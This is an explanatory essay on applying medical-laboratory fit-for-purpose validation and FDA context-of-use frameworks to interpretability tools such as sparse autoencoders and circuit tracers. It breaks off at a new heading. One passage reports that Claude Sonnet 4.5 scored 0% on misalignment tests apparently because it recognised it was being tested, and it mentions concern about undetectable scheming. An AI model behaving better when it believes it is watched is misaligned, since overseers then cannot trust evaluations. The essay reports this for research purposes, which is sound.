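# Fit-for-purpose validation from measurement science as a standard for interpretability tools

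## What are these tools, and what is the dispute over using them?

A laboratory uses fit-for-purpose validation to decide whether it can rely on a measuring method. It specifies the intended use, estimates how large the method's errors tend to be, and accepts the method if errors of that size do not interfere with that use. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field that tries to work out which internal steps lead a neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to a given answer. Its tools also make errors, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on the results.

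The dispute centres on two kinds of tool. Sparse dictionaries split a model's internal state into many separate parts, which people then label. Circuit tracers map how those parts combine to produce an answer.

### Activations, neurons and dictionaries

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. The numbers at each point are the model's activations. In some parts of the network, each number comes from one artificial neuron, so one way to try to interpret the model is to find out what each neuron represents.

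Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a single concept. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal case as a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards blue things when its activation is increased. But many neurons, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to humans. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have neurons to spare.

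If concepts lie smeared across neurons, the thing to look for is a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the commonest sparse dictionary, is a small network that learns a large set of such directions. It takes an activation x and does two things:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that in the simplest version sets every negative number to zero. The result z is a long list, mostly zeros, with one entry for each learned unit of the dictionary, called a latent. The second line is the decoder. It adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its entry in z, plus another offset, to give x̂, an attempt to rebuild x. A feature is the property inside the model that a latent is meant to capture.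 Researchers disagree about whether features exist as definite units.

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of z and multiplies the sum by λ, a penalty weight that the researcher chooses. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active at once, which makes the list of active latents easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

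An invented example with three latents illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a model with two neurons has to represent three topics, sport, money and France. The dictionary has learned one direction for each topic, evenly spaced around a circle: sport is (1, 0), money is (−0.5, 0.87) and France is (−0.5, −0.87). All three topics change the first neuron's activation, so it is polysemantic. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions and that both offsets are zero.

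A text purely about sport gives x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for sport, −1 for money and −1 for France, and σ sets the negative values to 0, leaving z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), an exact copy of x.

If a text contains two units of sport and one of money, its activation is x = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5 for sport, 0 for money and −1.5 for France, so z = (1.5, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1.5, 0). The money latent is 0 even though the text contains money, and the reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation, measured by squared length (0.75 out of 3).

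The error is partly due to the encoder, which makes one quick pass instead of searching for the best list. The list z = (2, 1, 0) would have rebuilt x exactly. Older dictionary methods did search for the best list for each input, but Barez and colleagues note that this does not scale to modern language models. The penalty weight λ also matters. At λ = 0.4, the exact list has a loss of 1.2 and the list without money has a loss of 1.35, so training would favour the exact list. At λ = 1, the losses are 3 and 2.25, so training would favour leaving money out.

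The sparsity penalty also makes the dictionary consistently underestimate how active a latent should be, even on the pure sport text. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the sport latent is 1.8, although the true amount is 2. Later designs avoid this effect, called shrinkage, for instance by keeping only the k largest entries without penalizing their size. These designs achieve a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

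Real dictionaries have thousands or millions of latents, which are unlabeled at first. A person or another language model reads the passages where a latent is most active and writes a label that seems to fit. Unlike the labels given in the example, each of these is a guess that somebody has to test.

### What transcoders and attribution graphs add

An SAE describes the contents of an activation at one point in the network, but not how the model computed it. Transcoders model part of that computation. Most layers contain a block of neurons (the MLP) that turns one set of activations into another, and a transcoder is trained to imitate this step with a sparse set of latents. The trained transcoder can then replace the block.

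In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, they trained versions with between 300,000 and 30 million latents. Like many authors, they call the latents "features". Replacing the MLP blocks with these latents gives a replacement model, a readable stand-in for the original. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model they built predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts.

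To study a single prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and freeze the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. The patched model then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. In the patched model, one latent's influence on another is the first latent's activity times the weight connecting the two. If the activity is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the influence is 1.5. The influences on a latent add up to its input. An attribution graph shows these influences as links between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which hold the parts the transcoder failed to reproduce. No links run into an error node, so the graph doesn't show where its contents came from.

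One of their prompts is the unfinished acronym "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, three paths run from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to the output, through latents that appear to represent "say a word's first letter in this position". The word National has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which they froze.

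Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so researchers prune the graph. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%, and hundreds of nodes can remain. The researcher then reads a pruned graph of a patched substitute for the model, with labels that somebody has guessed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the patched version matches the original's output by construction and may still reach it by a different route. They therefore test their graphs by disturbing latents in the real model and checking whether the effects match the graph. The effects generally do, with some deviations.

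### Use them now, or wait?

Nobody in the field claims that these tools are accurate. The dispute is over whether findings made with today's tools should wait for better methods or whether an imperfect tool is usable once people know its error, though the published positions are less clear-cut.

Ameisen and colleagues side with those who use the tools. In March 2025 they called the methods then available an imperfect way of finding features, but judged the results interpretable enough to build circuits from. They predicted that something better than their own transcoders would probably be developed, but saw no reason to wait for it.

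*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), published on 3 December 2025, makes the fullest case for working with incomplete understanding. Neel Nanda was writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its work by proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for a real safety goal. His leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's tests, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers did not need to understand the whole model to subtract the direction in its activations associated with that awareness, which raised the rate to about 8%.

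But the same example counts against dictionaries, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that SAEs did no better there than the simple subtraction. The team had also expected detectors built on SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. Because of these results, the team cut back its SAE research, although SAEs had been useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows about a person or place. The clearest advocate of using imperfect tools had concluded that this one did not justify the effort going into it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also advises designing new methods only after simple ones have failed.

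Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which defends the goal of understanding networks fully. His main reasons are that outward behaviour may not reveal whether a model is scheming, and that future systems will differ from today's, so a fix that nobody understands could stop working without warning. But he writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can think of. A strong test of a label, for example, would replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from the label alone and check whether the model still performs.

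Gao wants researchers to use weaker tests for now, rather than wait, and to keep moving to stronger ones. He considers Anthropic's circuit tracing a legitimate route to full understanding that gives up some rigour for scale.

Christopher Potts of Stanford comes closest to arguing for waiting, though only on safety decisions. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published in August 2025, he asks what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing of its behaviour and fund interpretability as a long-term investment. His evidence is the episode in which GPT-4o became excessively flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt, and as far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. This is one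 case, and it predates the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is stronger evidence for examining internals, although the technique that worked in that audit was neither a dictionary nor a circuit tracer.

Both camps drew objections. A commenter under Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable, because being sure of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could overturn the answer, and models contain too much detail for that. The commenter added that anyone who settles for good heuristic arguments instead has more or less joined the pragmatists. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts Nanda's general approach but objects that his post does not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the goal behind it. This gap is serious because the proxy task is the only check the approach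 has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, calls for both wider use of current methods and better ones.

Much of this dispute is about where future research effort should go. Someone could agree with Gao on that and still think a particular finding, made with a particular tool, is good enough to act on today.

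### A different question, and no standard for answering it

Measurement scientists usually judge whether a tool is good enough for a particular use, not whether it is good in general, and this helps with the second question. Whether the three-latent dictionary passes, for example, depends on what it is used for. The money latent's failure to activate does little harm if someone only wants a list of topics to look at more closely, but it rules the dictionary out for certifying that a text has nothing to do with money.

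Nanda's team, which spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), complained that they could not interpret the standard reconstruction score. They asked "What error do we need", and how anyone would turn the answer into knowledge of what SAEs can do. Nobody can answer these questions from the score alone, because the tolerable error depends on what the SAE is used for.

Accounts from within the field suggest that no standard for interpretability tools is in general use. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standardised system for auditing its experiments, so people who might use the findings in medicine or autonomous vehicles cannot certify them. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third that later found both partly right. As models for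 an auditing system, they point to MIAME, which lists what biologists must report about a gene-expression experiment, and GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence. Barez and colleagues also describe a lack of standardised evaluation. Neither paper surveys the catalogues of standards bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation, or NIST, the US measurement institute, so those catalogues could still contain a document relevant to these tools.

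Two shorter papers suggest that a standard may be far off. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of method on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none meets all three criteria. SAEs get a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that the checks researchers usually report do not test the assumptions behind their causal claims. For instance, changing one component may alter the output while other pathways carry the same effect. The paper's audit found no dedicated section stating such assumptions, but it is thin evidence about the full texts because it covered ten hand-picked papers and coded another thirty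 only from abstracts and metadata.

The field has no standard, only proposals. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failures and criticisms. Guidelines would slowly emerge from these posts, though they warn against treating any guideline as a certificate of correctness. Barez and colleagues offer a more detailed proposal, which would score every method on five criteria: whether its attributions match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether its results survive a change of random seed or wording, whether the parts it picks out are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. They also list unclear intended use among the field's problems, but do not include intended use in the criteria.

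## How does a laboratory decide that an imperfect instrument is good enough?

Medical laboratories begin with the intended use, which the proposals for interpretability leave out. ISO includes it in its definition of validation. Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues (2010) conclude in *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs* that comparing a method's errors with a limit that isn't tied to a purpose does not validate the method, although it can still reveal a faulty instrument.

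Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to introduce a new blood test for total cholesterol.

### What the test measures

The laboratory first states the measurand, the quantity it intends to measure. For a cholesterol test, this is the total concentration of cholesterol in a person's blood serum at the moment of sampling, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle, so a method that responded to only some of them would be measuring something else, even if its readings were consistent. The laboratory also writes down how doctors will use the result, such as to decide whether to start treatment.

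The laboratory then needs samples for which it knows the right answer. For most drugs this is easy, because the drug is not in anyone's blood until they take it. The laboratory can add a weighed amount of pure drug to drug-free blood and check whether the method finds that amount. ICH, an international council that harmonises technical rules for medicines, publishes the leading guideline, *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), usually called M10. Under M10, the added substance should be identical to the drug, with documents to prove its purity.

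Everyone's blood contains cholesterol, so a laboratory has no natural blank sample for a cholesterol test. ICH describes several ways round this problem for drugs that the body also makes, and one of them, standard addition, needs no blank. The laboratory splits a sample into portions, adds a different known amount of cholesterol to all but one, and measures how much the signal rises. If the untouched portion gives a signal of 40, and adding 100 and 200 mg/dL gives 60 and 80, then each 100 mg/dL adds 20 to the signal, so the original 40 must have come from 200 mg/dL. The method only works if the signal rises in a straight line.

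### Bias and precision

The laboratory now takes a reference sample whose true value is 200 mg/dL and measures it once a day for five days. The readings are 197, 211, 204, 199 and 209. Their average is 204, which is 2% too high. This systematic difference is the bias.

The readings also scatter around their own average, with a standard deviation of about 6 mg/dL. Laboratories usually express precision as the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, here 3%. Taking more readings averages out the scatter, but the average stays near 204 mg/dL.

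Shrinkage in the three-latent dictionary is a bias in this sense, since a true amount of 2 always comes out as 1.8. The shortfall is a fixed 0.2, so a true amount of 1 would come out as 0.8, a bias of 20% instead of 10%. The percentage bias of a laboratory instrument can also change with the amount measured, so laboratories check bias at several concentrations. A correlation coefficient does not reveal bias, because an instrument that reads 10% too high on every sample still correlates perfectly with the truth. Westgard (2022), in *Perspectives on Analytical Quality Management*, recalls that laboratories nonetheless typically compared methods by correlation in the early 1970s.

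Five readings are too few to estimate precision or bias well. Westgard and Westgard's *Total Analytic Error* reports that the US agency overseeing clinical laboratories recommends at least 20 control measurements for precision and 20 patient samples to check the manufacturer's claim about bias. For drug assays that use chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample before measuring them, ICH asks for at least five measurements at each of four concentrations in each of at least three runs, or at least 60 measurements in total.

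A run is a batch of samples that the laboratory processes together with one calibration. Readings within a run usually agree best because they share the same reagents and calibration errors. Suppose the cholesterol readings vary by 2% within a run. Differences between days then account for the rest of the 3%, and because the squares add up, their share is √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2%. A patient's sample goes into one run on one day, so the 3% figure applies to it, and 2% would understate the variation.

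Results from different laboratories usually differ even more, partly because each laboratory has its own bias, which is a constant error within that laboratory but looks like scatter across many. When a study combines results from two laboratories, ICH requires both to measure the same control samples, at least three times at each of three concentrations, and at least 30 real samples if available. It suggests ways to check for a systematic difference between the two sets of results but sets no limit on its size.

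### Range and interference

So far the laboratory knows its errors at one concentration. To find the range in which those errors stay acceptable, it prepares samples at six or more known concentrations, fits a calibration curve, and checks bias and precision at both ends and in between. The bottom of this range is the lower limit of quantification, below which the laboratory does not report a number. This limit is usually higher than the limit of detection, the smallest amount that the method can reliably distinguish from zero.

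Ligand binding assays, which use antibodies or similar molecules that bind to the target, sometimes give a weaker signal when the target is very concentrated, so a very high concentration can look like a moderate one. ICH therefore asks laboratories to measure a sample from above the assay's range both undiluted and at three or more dilutions.

Dilution also tests whether the substance in patients behaves like the calibration standard. If it does, a sample diluted to half strength should read half as much, and doubling that reading should give the original figure. In an example from *Fit-for-Purpose Method Development and Validation for Successful Biomarker Measurement* (Lee, Devanarayan and colleagues, 2006), the results after correcting for dilution varied by 5.1% in one type of sample and by 58.7% in another. In the second type, the answer depended on how much the laboratory had diluted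 the sample.

Interference is the effect of other substances on the reading. For chromatography, ICH asks for blank samples from at least six sources, and any stray signal must stay below 20% of the signal from the lowest quantifiable amount. Laboratories also check for interference from closely related molecules, fatty blood, and blood in which red cells have burst. The toy dictionary would fail such a test. Its money latent reads 1 on a text with one unit of money and nothing else, but 0 when two units of sport are added. Testing more pure samples would not have revealed this problem.

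Interference often affects one patient and not the next. If something in a particular person's blood adds 10 mg/dL, that person's reading is 5% too high at every visit, while the laboratory's figures for bias and precision look the same as before. As a remedy, Westgard and Westgard describe measuring the error directly by testing samples from at least 120 patients with both the new method and a reference method. Few hospitals can do this, so manufacturers mostly do it. Hospitals instead combine their separate estimates of bias and precision, which leaves out part of the interference.

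### One limit for both errors

Until the 1970s laboratories judged bias and precision separately. That made sense in research laboratories, where chemists measure a sample several times and average the results, so that bias is the main worry left. A hospital usually measures each patient's sample once, and both errors end up in the one reading. In 1974 Westgard, Carey and Wold proposed adding them together and comparing the sum with an allowable total error. In its one-sided form the rule is:

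|bias| + 1.65 × CV ≤ allowable total error

The factor 1.65 comes from the bell curve, in which 5% of readings lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average. For the cholesterol test, the sum is 2% + 1.65 × 3%, or about 7%, so when the true value is 200 mg/dL, about 95% of readings will be below 214 mg/dL.

The same instrument error can be tolerable for one substance and not for another. The American Proficiency Institute's *CLIA Regulated Analytes* (2026) lists the US limits for proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends samples to laboratories and grades their answers. The limit is 10% for total cholesterol and 5% for chloride, so a total error of 7% would be acceptable for cholesterol but not for chloride.

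If an instrument has a bias of 2% and a coefficient of variation (CV) of 3%, and its scatter follows a bell curve, about 17% of its readings would be more than 5% out, but only about 0.4% would be more than 10% out. Judging the bias and CV separately would hide how many readings are more than 5% out, since each is below 5%.

CLSI's *EP21*, a laboratory standard for estimating total error, has the user choose the allowable limit before the evaluation. Otherwise, a laboratory that had already measured a total error of 7% might be tempted to set the limit at 8%.

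Choosing the limit is harder. The US agencies intended their limits for scoring proficiency tests and based them on empirical data and clinical relevance, according to the Federal Register (2022). Westgard and Westgard nevertheless point laboratories to lists of such limits when they need one of their own. The lists can differ. For HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, the federal limit is 8%, but the College of American Pathologists (CAP) has a limit of 6% and now grades laboratories against both. A method with a total error of 7% would meet the federal limit but not CAP's. More measurements would not settle which limit is right, because the disagreement is about how much error doctors can tolerate.

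Participants at a 1976 conference in Aspen tried to derive limits on a blood test's variability from biology. People's blood values vary naturally, and a test only has to be steady compared with that variation. The participants agreed that a method's variance (the square of its standard deviation) should be at most a quarter of the natural variance. If cholesterol naturally varies by 6%, the method may vary by 3%, and the combined variation is √(6² + 3²), or 6.7%, which is only about 12% larger than the natural variation alone.

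They set no goal for bias. Many assumed that a laboratory could compensate for its bias by working out its normal range with the same method. This is reasonable if doctors compare patients only with that laboratory's own range, but it fails if a doctor applies a national treatment threshold, or if a hospital uses two methods for the same substance, which was Westgard's objection at the time.

The 1974 rule has critics on both sides, and some find it too lenient. Later papers by Westgard and others raised the multiplier to 4, 5 or even 6 standard deviations, partly because a laboratory can detect problems more easily when a method has a wider margin. With a multiplier of 4, the cholesterol test has a total error of 14% and fails even the 10% limit. The Westgards earn money from Westgard QC, a company whose name appears on much of this work, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

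Metrologists, who study the theory of measurement, object to adding bias and imprecision. By Westgard's account, they hold that a laboratory should eliminate a bias, correct it or ignore it, and should describe what remains as measurement uncertainty. *Analytical Sigma metrics*, by Westgard, Bayat and Westgard, reports that the dispute became serious enough for a 2014 conference in Milan to consider whether to keep total error. A hospital whose cholesterol test reads 2% high could divide its results by 1.02. But it must first know the bias accurately, and until it makes the correction, patients receive readings that contain both errors.

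### The limits in M10

ICH sets fixed limits for drug assays. The limits differ between chromatography and binding assays, and are looser at the edges of the measuring range, where measurement is hardest.

| | Chromatography | Binding assays |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | within 15% (20% at the lowest level) | within 20% (25% at the lowest and highest levels) |
| Precision (CV) | at most 15% (20% at the lowest level) | at most 20% (25% at the lowest and highest levels) |
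| Bias and CV added together | no limit | at most 30% (40% at the lowest and highest levels) |
| Control samples in each routine run | two thirds within 15% | two thirds within 20% |
| Real samples measured again | two thirds agree within 20% | two thirds agree within 30% |

These limits are wider than those for hospital tests. A chromatography method with a bias of 15% and a CV of 15% would pass, although its total error under the 1974 rule is about 40%. For binding assays, ICH does cap the combined error, but it adds the bias and the CV without multiplying the CV by 1.65. A binding assay with those same errors would exactly meet the 30% cap, yet about 16% of its readings would be more than 30% too high.

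The check in the last row of the table addresses a weakness of the others. Laboratories make their control samples by adding the drug to blank blood, but patients' blood can behave differently, for instance because the body has turned some of the drug into other substances. ICH therefore has laboratories remeasure 10% of the first 1,000 patient samples, and 5% of any beyond that, on another day. A study with 3,000 samples needs 200 repeats. Agreement between the two results shows that the method is repeatable on real samples, though both could share the same bias.

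Cummings and colleagues doubt that fixed limits of this kind establish fitness for any purpose. If a laboratory accepts a run because four of six control samples came within 15% of their known values, a third of the patients' results may be off by more than 15%, and the rule doesn't take into account whether errors that large matter for the intended use. They prefer a limit based on total error, together with a calculated interval that should contain, say, 95% of future results, so that a user can see how many results are likely to fall outside the limit.

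ICH accepts departures from its recommendations if a company justifies them scientifically, and it lets companies decide how thoroughly to check methods whose results will not go to a regulator. Its recommended numbers are best understood as a default for one use, measuring drug levels in studies that support an application for approval.

### Where "fit for purpose" came from

M10 does not cover biomarkers such as cholesterol, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body or how it responds to treatment. Tests for biomarkers are harder to validate than tests for drugs because biomarkers are usually present in blood already, and because a protein may circulate in several forms while the laboratory has a pure sample of only one.

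The phrase "fit for purpose" was in use before it was applied to biomarkers, and slides from a talk hosted by the National Cancer Institute trace it to the nursing literature of 1978. Its present meaning in this field goes back to a workshop that the American Association of Pharmaceutical Scientists (AAPS) and a society of assay specialists held in October 2003, and to the paper that Lee and colleagues published in 2006. The paper proposed matching the effort spent on validation to how the measurement would be used. Nearly all of its authors worked for drug companies or contract laboratories, which would have to pay for that effort.

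Lee and colleagues describe validation as a cycle:

1. In pre-validation, the laboratory decides what the data are for and chooses an assay.
2. Exploratory validation gives a rough idea of the errors, enough to look for large effects when screening possible drugs.
3. Advanced validation is more thorough and supports critical decisions, such as monitoring a drug's safety or applying for approval.
4. In-study validation checks how the assay performs on the samples of an actual trial.

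A laboratory can return to an earlier stage because of what it learns at a later one. According to the National Cancer Institute slides, it should consider every element, from range to sample storage, at every stage, and only the degree of certainty changes. For example, it first states the smallest amount the assay needs to detect, later estimates the smallest amount it can detect, and finally establishes that limit properly. How much certainty each stage needs is a matter of opinion, though, and according to the slides, shortcuts early on can increase the risks later. A company can also avoid a test it would like to skip by calling the purpose exploratory.

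The 2006 paper also made a lasting contribution by dividing assays into four classes, according to what the laboratory has available to calibrate against. Cummings and colleagues count five, apparently because they split the last class in two.

A definitive quantitative assay uses a pure, well-understood standard that is the same as the biomarker, as some mass spectrometry methods do. Only this type of assay lets the laboratory determine how close a reading is to the true amount in the patient. In a relative quantitative assay, such as most antibody tests for proteins, the standard is only similar to the biomarker. The laboratory can measure how well the assay recovers the standard, but it cannot be sure that the patient's own protein behaves the same way.

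A quasi-quantitative assay gives a continuous number but has no standard to calibrate it against. Cummings and colleagues describe a commercial test of this kind for DNA fragments released by dying cells. It came with a positive control but no calibration standard, so its readings were amounts of light absorbed. The control samples were of limited value because they were made in salt solution instead of blood, so the researchers relied mainly on measuring patients' samples twice and checking that the fragments survived storage. They then used the assay in trials and found it useful as a marker of drug effect and for predicting the response to chemotherapy. Latent activations in a real dictionary look most like these readings, since they are also continuous numbers with no standard.

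A qualitative assay sorts samples into categories, such as tumours that do or do not carry a certain gene product. The laboratory measures how often the assay misses the target or reports it when it is absent, because bias in the earlier sense does not apply. If there is no earlier evidence, one US protocol for diagnostic tests calls for at least 50 positive and 50 negative samples, tested over 10 to 20 days.

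The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since adopted the phrase. Its guidance *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers* (2026), first issued in January 2025, recommends a fit-for-purpose approach to deciding how much validation an assay needs. If the data will support a regulatory decision, for example as the main evidence that a drug is safe and effective, the company should fully validate the assay, as M10 describes. If the data only inform the company's own choices, such as which candidate drug to pursue, the company decides how much validation is appropriate.

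In either case, FDA wants to know whether the method measures the intended substance, how much its results vary, over what range they are reliable, and how collecting and storing the samples affects them. The recommendations are not binding.

FDA also makes M10 the starting point, even though M10 excludes biomarkers. *Why is Biomarker Assay Validation Different from that of Pharmacokinetic Assays?*, a page from the contract laboratory BioAgilytix, points out this tension. FDA accepts that some of the M10 criteria will not apply and asks companies to justify the differences. It may keep a common starting point because past submissions varied so much. An older set of FDA slides describes biomarker submissions whose validation ranged from almost none to outstanding.

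### Validating the assay and qualifying the biomarker

A laboratory can measure cholesterol well without knowing whether cholesterol is worth measuring for a given decision. To find out, it needs what Lee and colleagues call clinical qualification, which means gathering evidence that links a biomarker to biological processes or patient outcomes.

An accurate measurement can be irrelevant to the clinical question. A laboratory could measure the length of patients' fingernails to within 1% and learn nothing about their hearts. Conversely, Cummings and colleagues observe that biomarkers often fail because the assay was poorly chosen or unvalidated, not because the underlying science was wrong.

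Qualification is also specific to a use. Evidence that people with high cholesterol have more heart attacks supports using a cholesterol test to estimate risk. It does not show that a new drug that lowers cholesterol also prevents heart attacks, because the drug might do harm in some other way. A trial that counted heart attacks would help answer that question, but a better cholesterol test would not.

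Analytical validation normally comes first, because a poor assay can hide a real link between a biomarker and an outcome. Suppose a biomarker's true level has a correlation of 0.6 with how long patients survive, and half of the variance in the assay's readings is measurement noise unrelated to survival. The observable correlation is then 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. Researchers could easily miss it in a small trial, and they could not tell from the trial alone whether the biomarker or the assay was at fault.

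## What would a statement of intended use say for an interpretability tool?

Qualification starts from a written statement of the decision that a measurement will support. FDA's draft guide *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) defines qualification as a determination that people can rely on a biomarker, for a specific interpretation, within a stated context of use. Once a biomarker has qualified, any company can use it in that context without proving its value again. The guide was still a draft in August 2026, marked "Not for implementation" on FDA's website.

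### FDA's framework for biomarkers

Under FDA's framework, the applicant first explains the need for a new biomarker by describing the tools that drug developers already have, where those tools fall short, and what the biomarker would add. For instance, developers usually detect kidney damage from a drug by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. FDA considers a rise in creatinine neither very sensitive nor very specific, so a more accurate marker would meet an obvious need.

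The next element is the context of use, a concise description of how developers will use the biomarker. It combines a category, such as diagnostic, prognostic or safety, with a proposed use. The proposed use covers the purpose and, where relevant, the stage of drug development, the people or animals involved, and how the drug works. One of FDA's examples is close to "a prognostic biomarker for choosing participants in trials of Alzheimer's drugs." Each application should cover a single context of use.

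Applicants often lack the data to support the context of use they want. FDA suggests they begin with a limited context, because using the biomarker there will produce evidence for a wider one later. A biomarker that shows how the body responds to a drug could first qualify for use in choosing doses, and later for use as the outcome a trial measures.

The applicant then sets out the benefits and risks, which FDA frames as four questions:

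1. Could the biomarker add value to drug development?
2. What other tools exist for the same purpose, and what would the biomarker add to them?
3. What would happen if the biomarker proved unsuitable for its use?
4. What could limit the harm if it performed worse than expected?

If a safety biomarker misses early signs of poisoning, trial participants may suffer serious reactions, and if it signals danger where there is none, a useful drug may never reach patients. Developers can reduce both risks by using the biomarker alongside existing safety checks.

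FDA weighs benefit against risk to decide how much evidence it expects, and it tolerates more uncertainty where the benefits far outweigh the risks. It sets no numerical threshold for how strongly a biomarker must track the outcome. For errors in the assay itself, it tells applicants to consider how well existing methods perform, how much the biomarker varies naturally, and the smallest change that would alter a decision. The last consideration is the most useful for interpretability because it replaces a vague demand for accuracy with a number that people can look up or dispute.

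FDA also divides a biomarker test into the material, the assay and the method for interpreting the readings, and wants applicants to validate all three. For a dictionary, the rough equivalents are the activations from a particular layer on particular texts, the trained dictionary, and the label and cut-off used to turn a latent's activity into a finding. Reconstruction scores are evidence only about the trained dictionary. A latent could respond consistently to one kind of text and still mislead users because its label is wrong.

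### Influence and consequence

The 2018 guide concerns biomarkers. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same idea to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA says on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* that this document is also a draft, and that the agency saw more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

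An applicant first writes down the question that the AI model will help answer, then the context of use, which here consists of the model's role and scope. The role is what the model does, and the scope covers what other evidence will contribute to the answer.

FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every trial participant has been spending 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model, with no other evidence, to decide which participants are at low risk and would go home. In the second, a manufacturer uses AI to check images of vials for the wrong fill volume, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from every batch.

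FDA rates the risk in each case by decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be, and model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the AI model. Decision consequence is high in both cases. A wrongly filled vial, for example, could lead to medication errors. The hospital model also has high influence, so its risk is high. The vial model has low influence because of the batch measurements, and FDA rates its risk as medium.

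Consequence depends on the question and is the same whichever tool a company uses to answer it. Influence depends on how the company uses the tool, so the company can change it. If the evidence for a model falls short, FDA lists five remedies: adding other evidence, testing more rigorously or adding training data, adding controls that limit the harm, changing the modelling approach, and rejecting or narrowing the context of use. Where a person acts on the model's output, the company should test how well the person and the model perform together.

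FDA may extend this approach. FDA (2026) outlines another possible risk framework with two axes in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and invites comments until 19 October 2026.

In FDA's scheme, the AI model is the measuring instrument, but in interpretability the model is what is being measured and the instrument is the dictionary or circuit tracer. The scheme still transfers easily because its two risk factors concern a decision and the evidence behind it. The three statements below apply FDA's format to interpretability. They have no official standing, and all their numbers are invented.

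### Proposing hypotheses

> Researchers use attribution graphs of one named model to propose explanations for its answers to single prompts. They accept an explanation only after an intervention in the original model confirms it.

A false positive here is a wrong explanation, which wastes one experiment. Suppose a graph suggests 20 explanations for an error and 5 survive testing. Three quarters of the suggestions were wrong, but if only 1 in 20 of the researchers' own guesses survives testing, they would have needed about 100 experiments to find 5 that survive without the graph.

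A false negative is a real mechanism that the graph leaves out. It usually does little harm, because the researchers are no worse off than before unless they stop looking. Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so an explanation that depends on how attention moves between tokens may never appear among the 20 listed. Researchers who treat the list as complete would then keep finding the same kind of mechanism.

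This use requires little evidence. Researchers need to know what share of the tool's suggestions hold up when tested, counting failures as well as successes. They also need to know whether a method that needs fewer resources does as well, which is FDA's question about other tools. The intervention they use for testing must be able to prove an explanation wrong, because the statement of intended use depends on it. FDA's 2025 draft leaves out AI for drug discovery, which is a similar situation because a poor candidate drug still has to get through later trials.

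### Flagging transcripts for people to read

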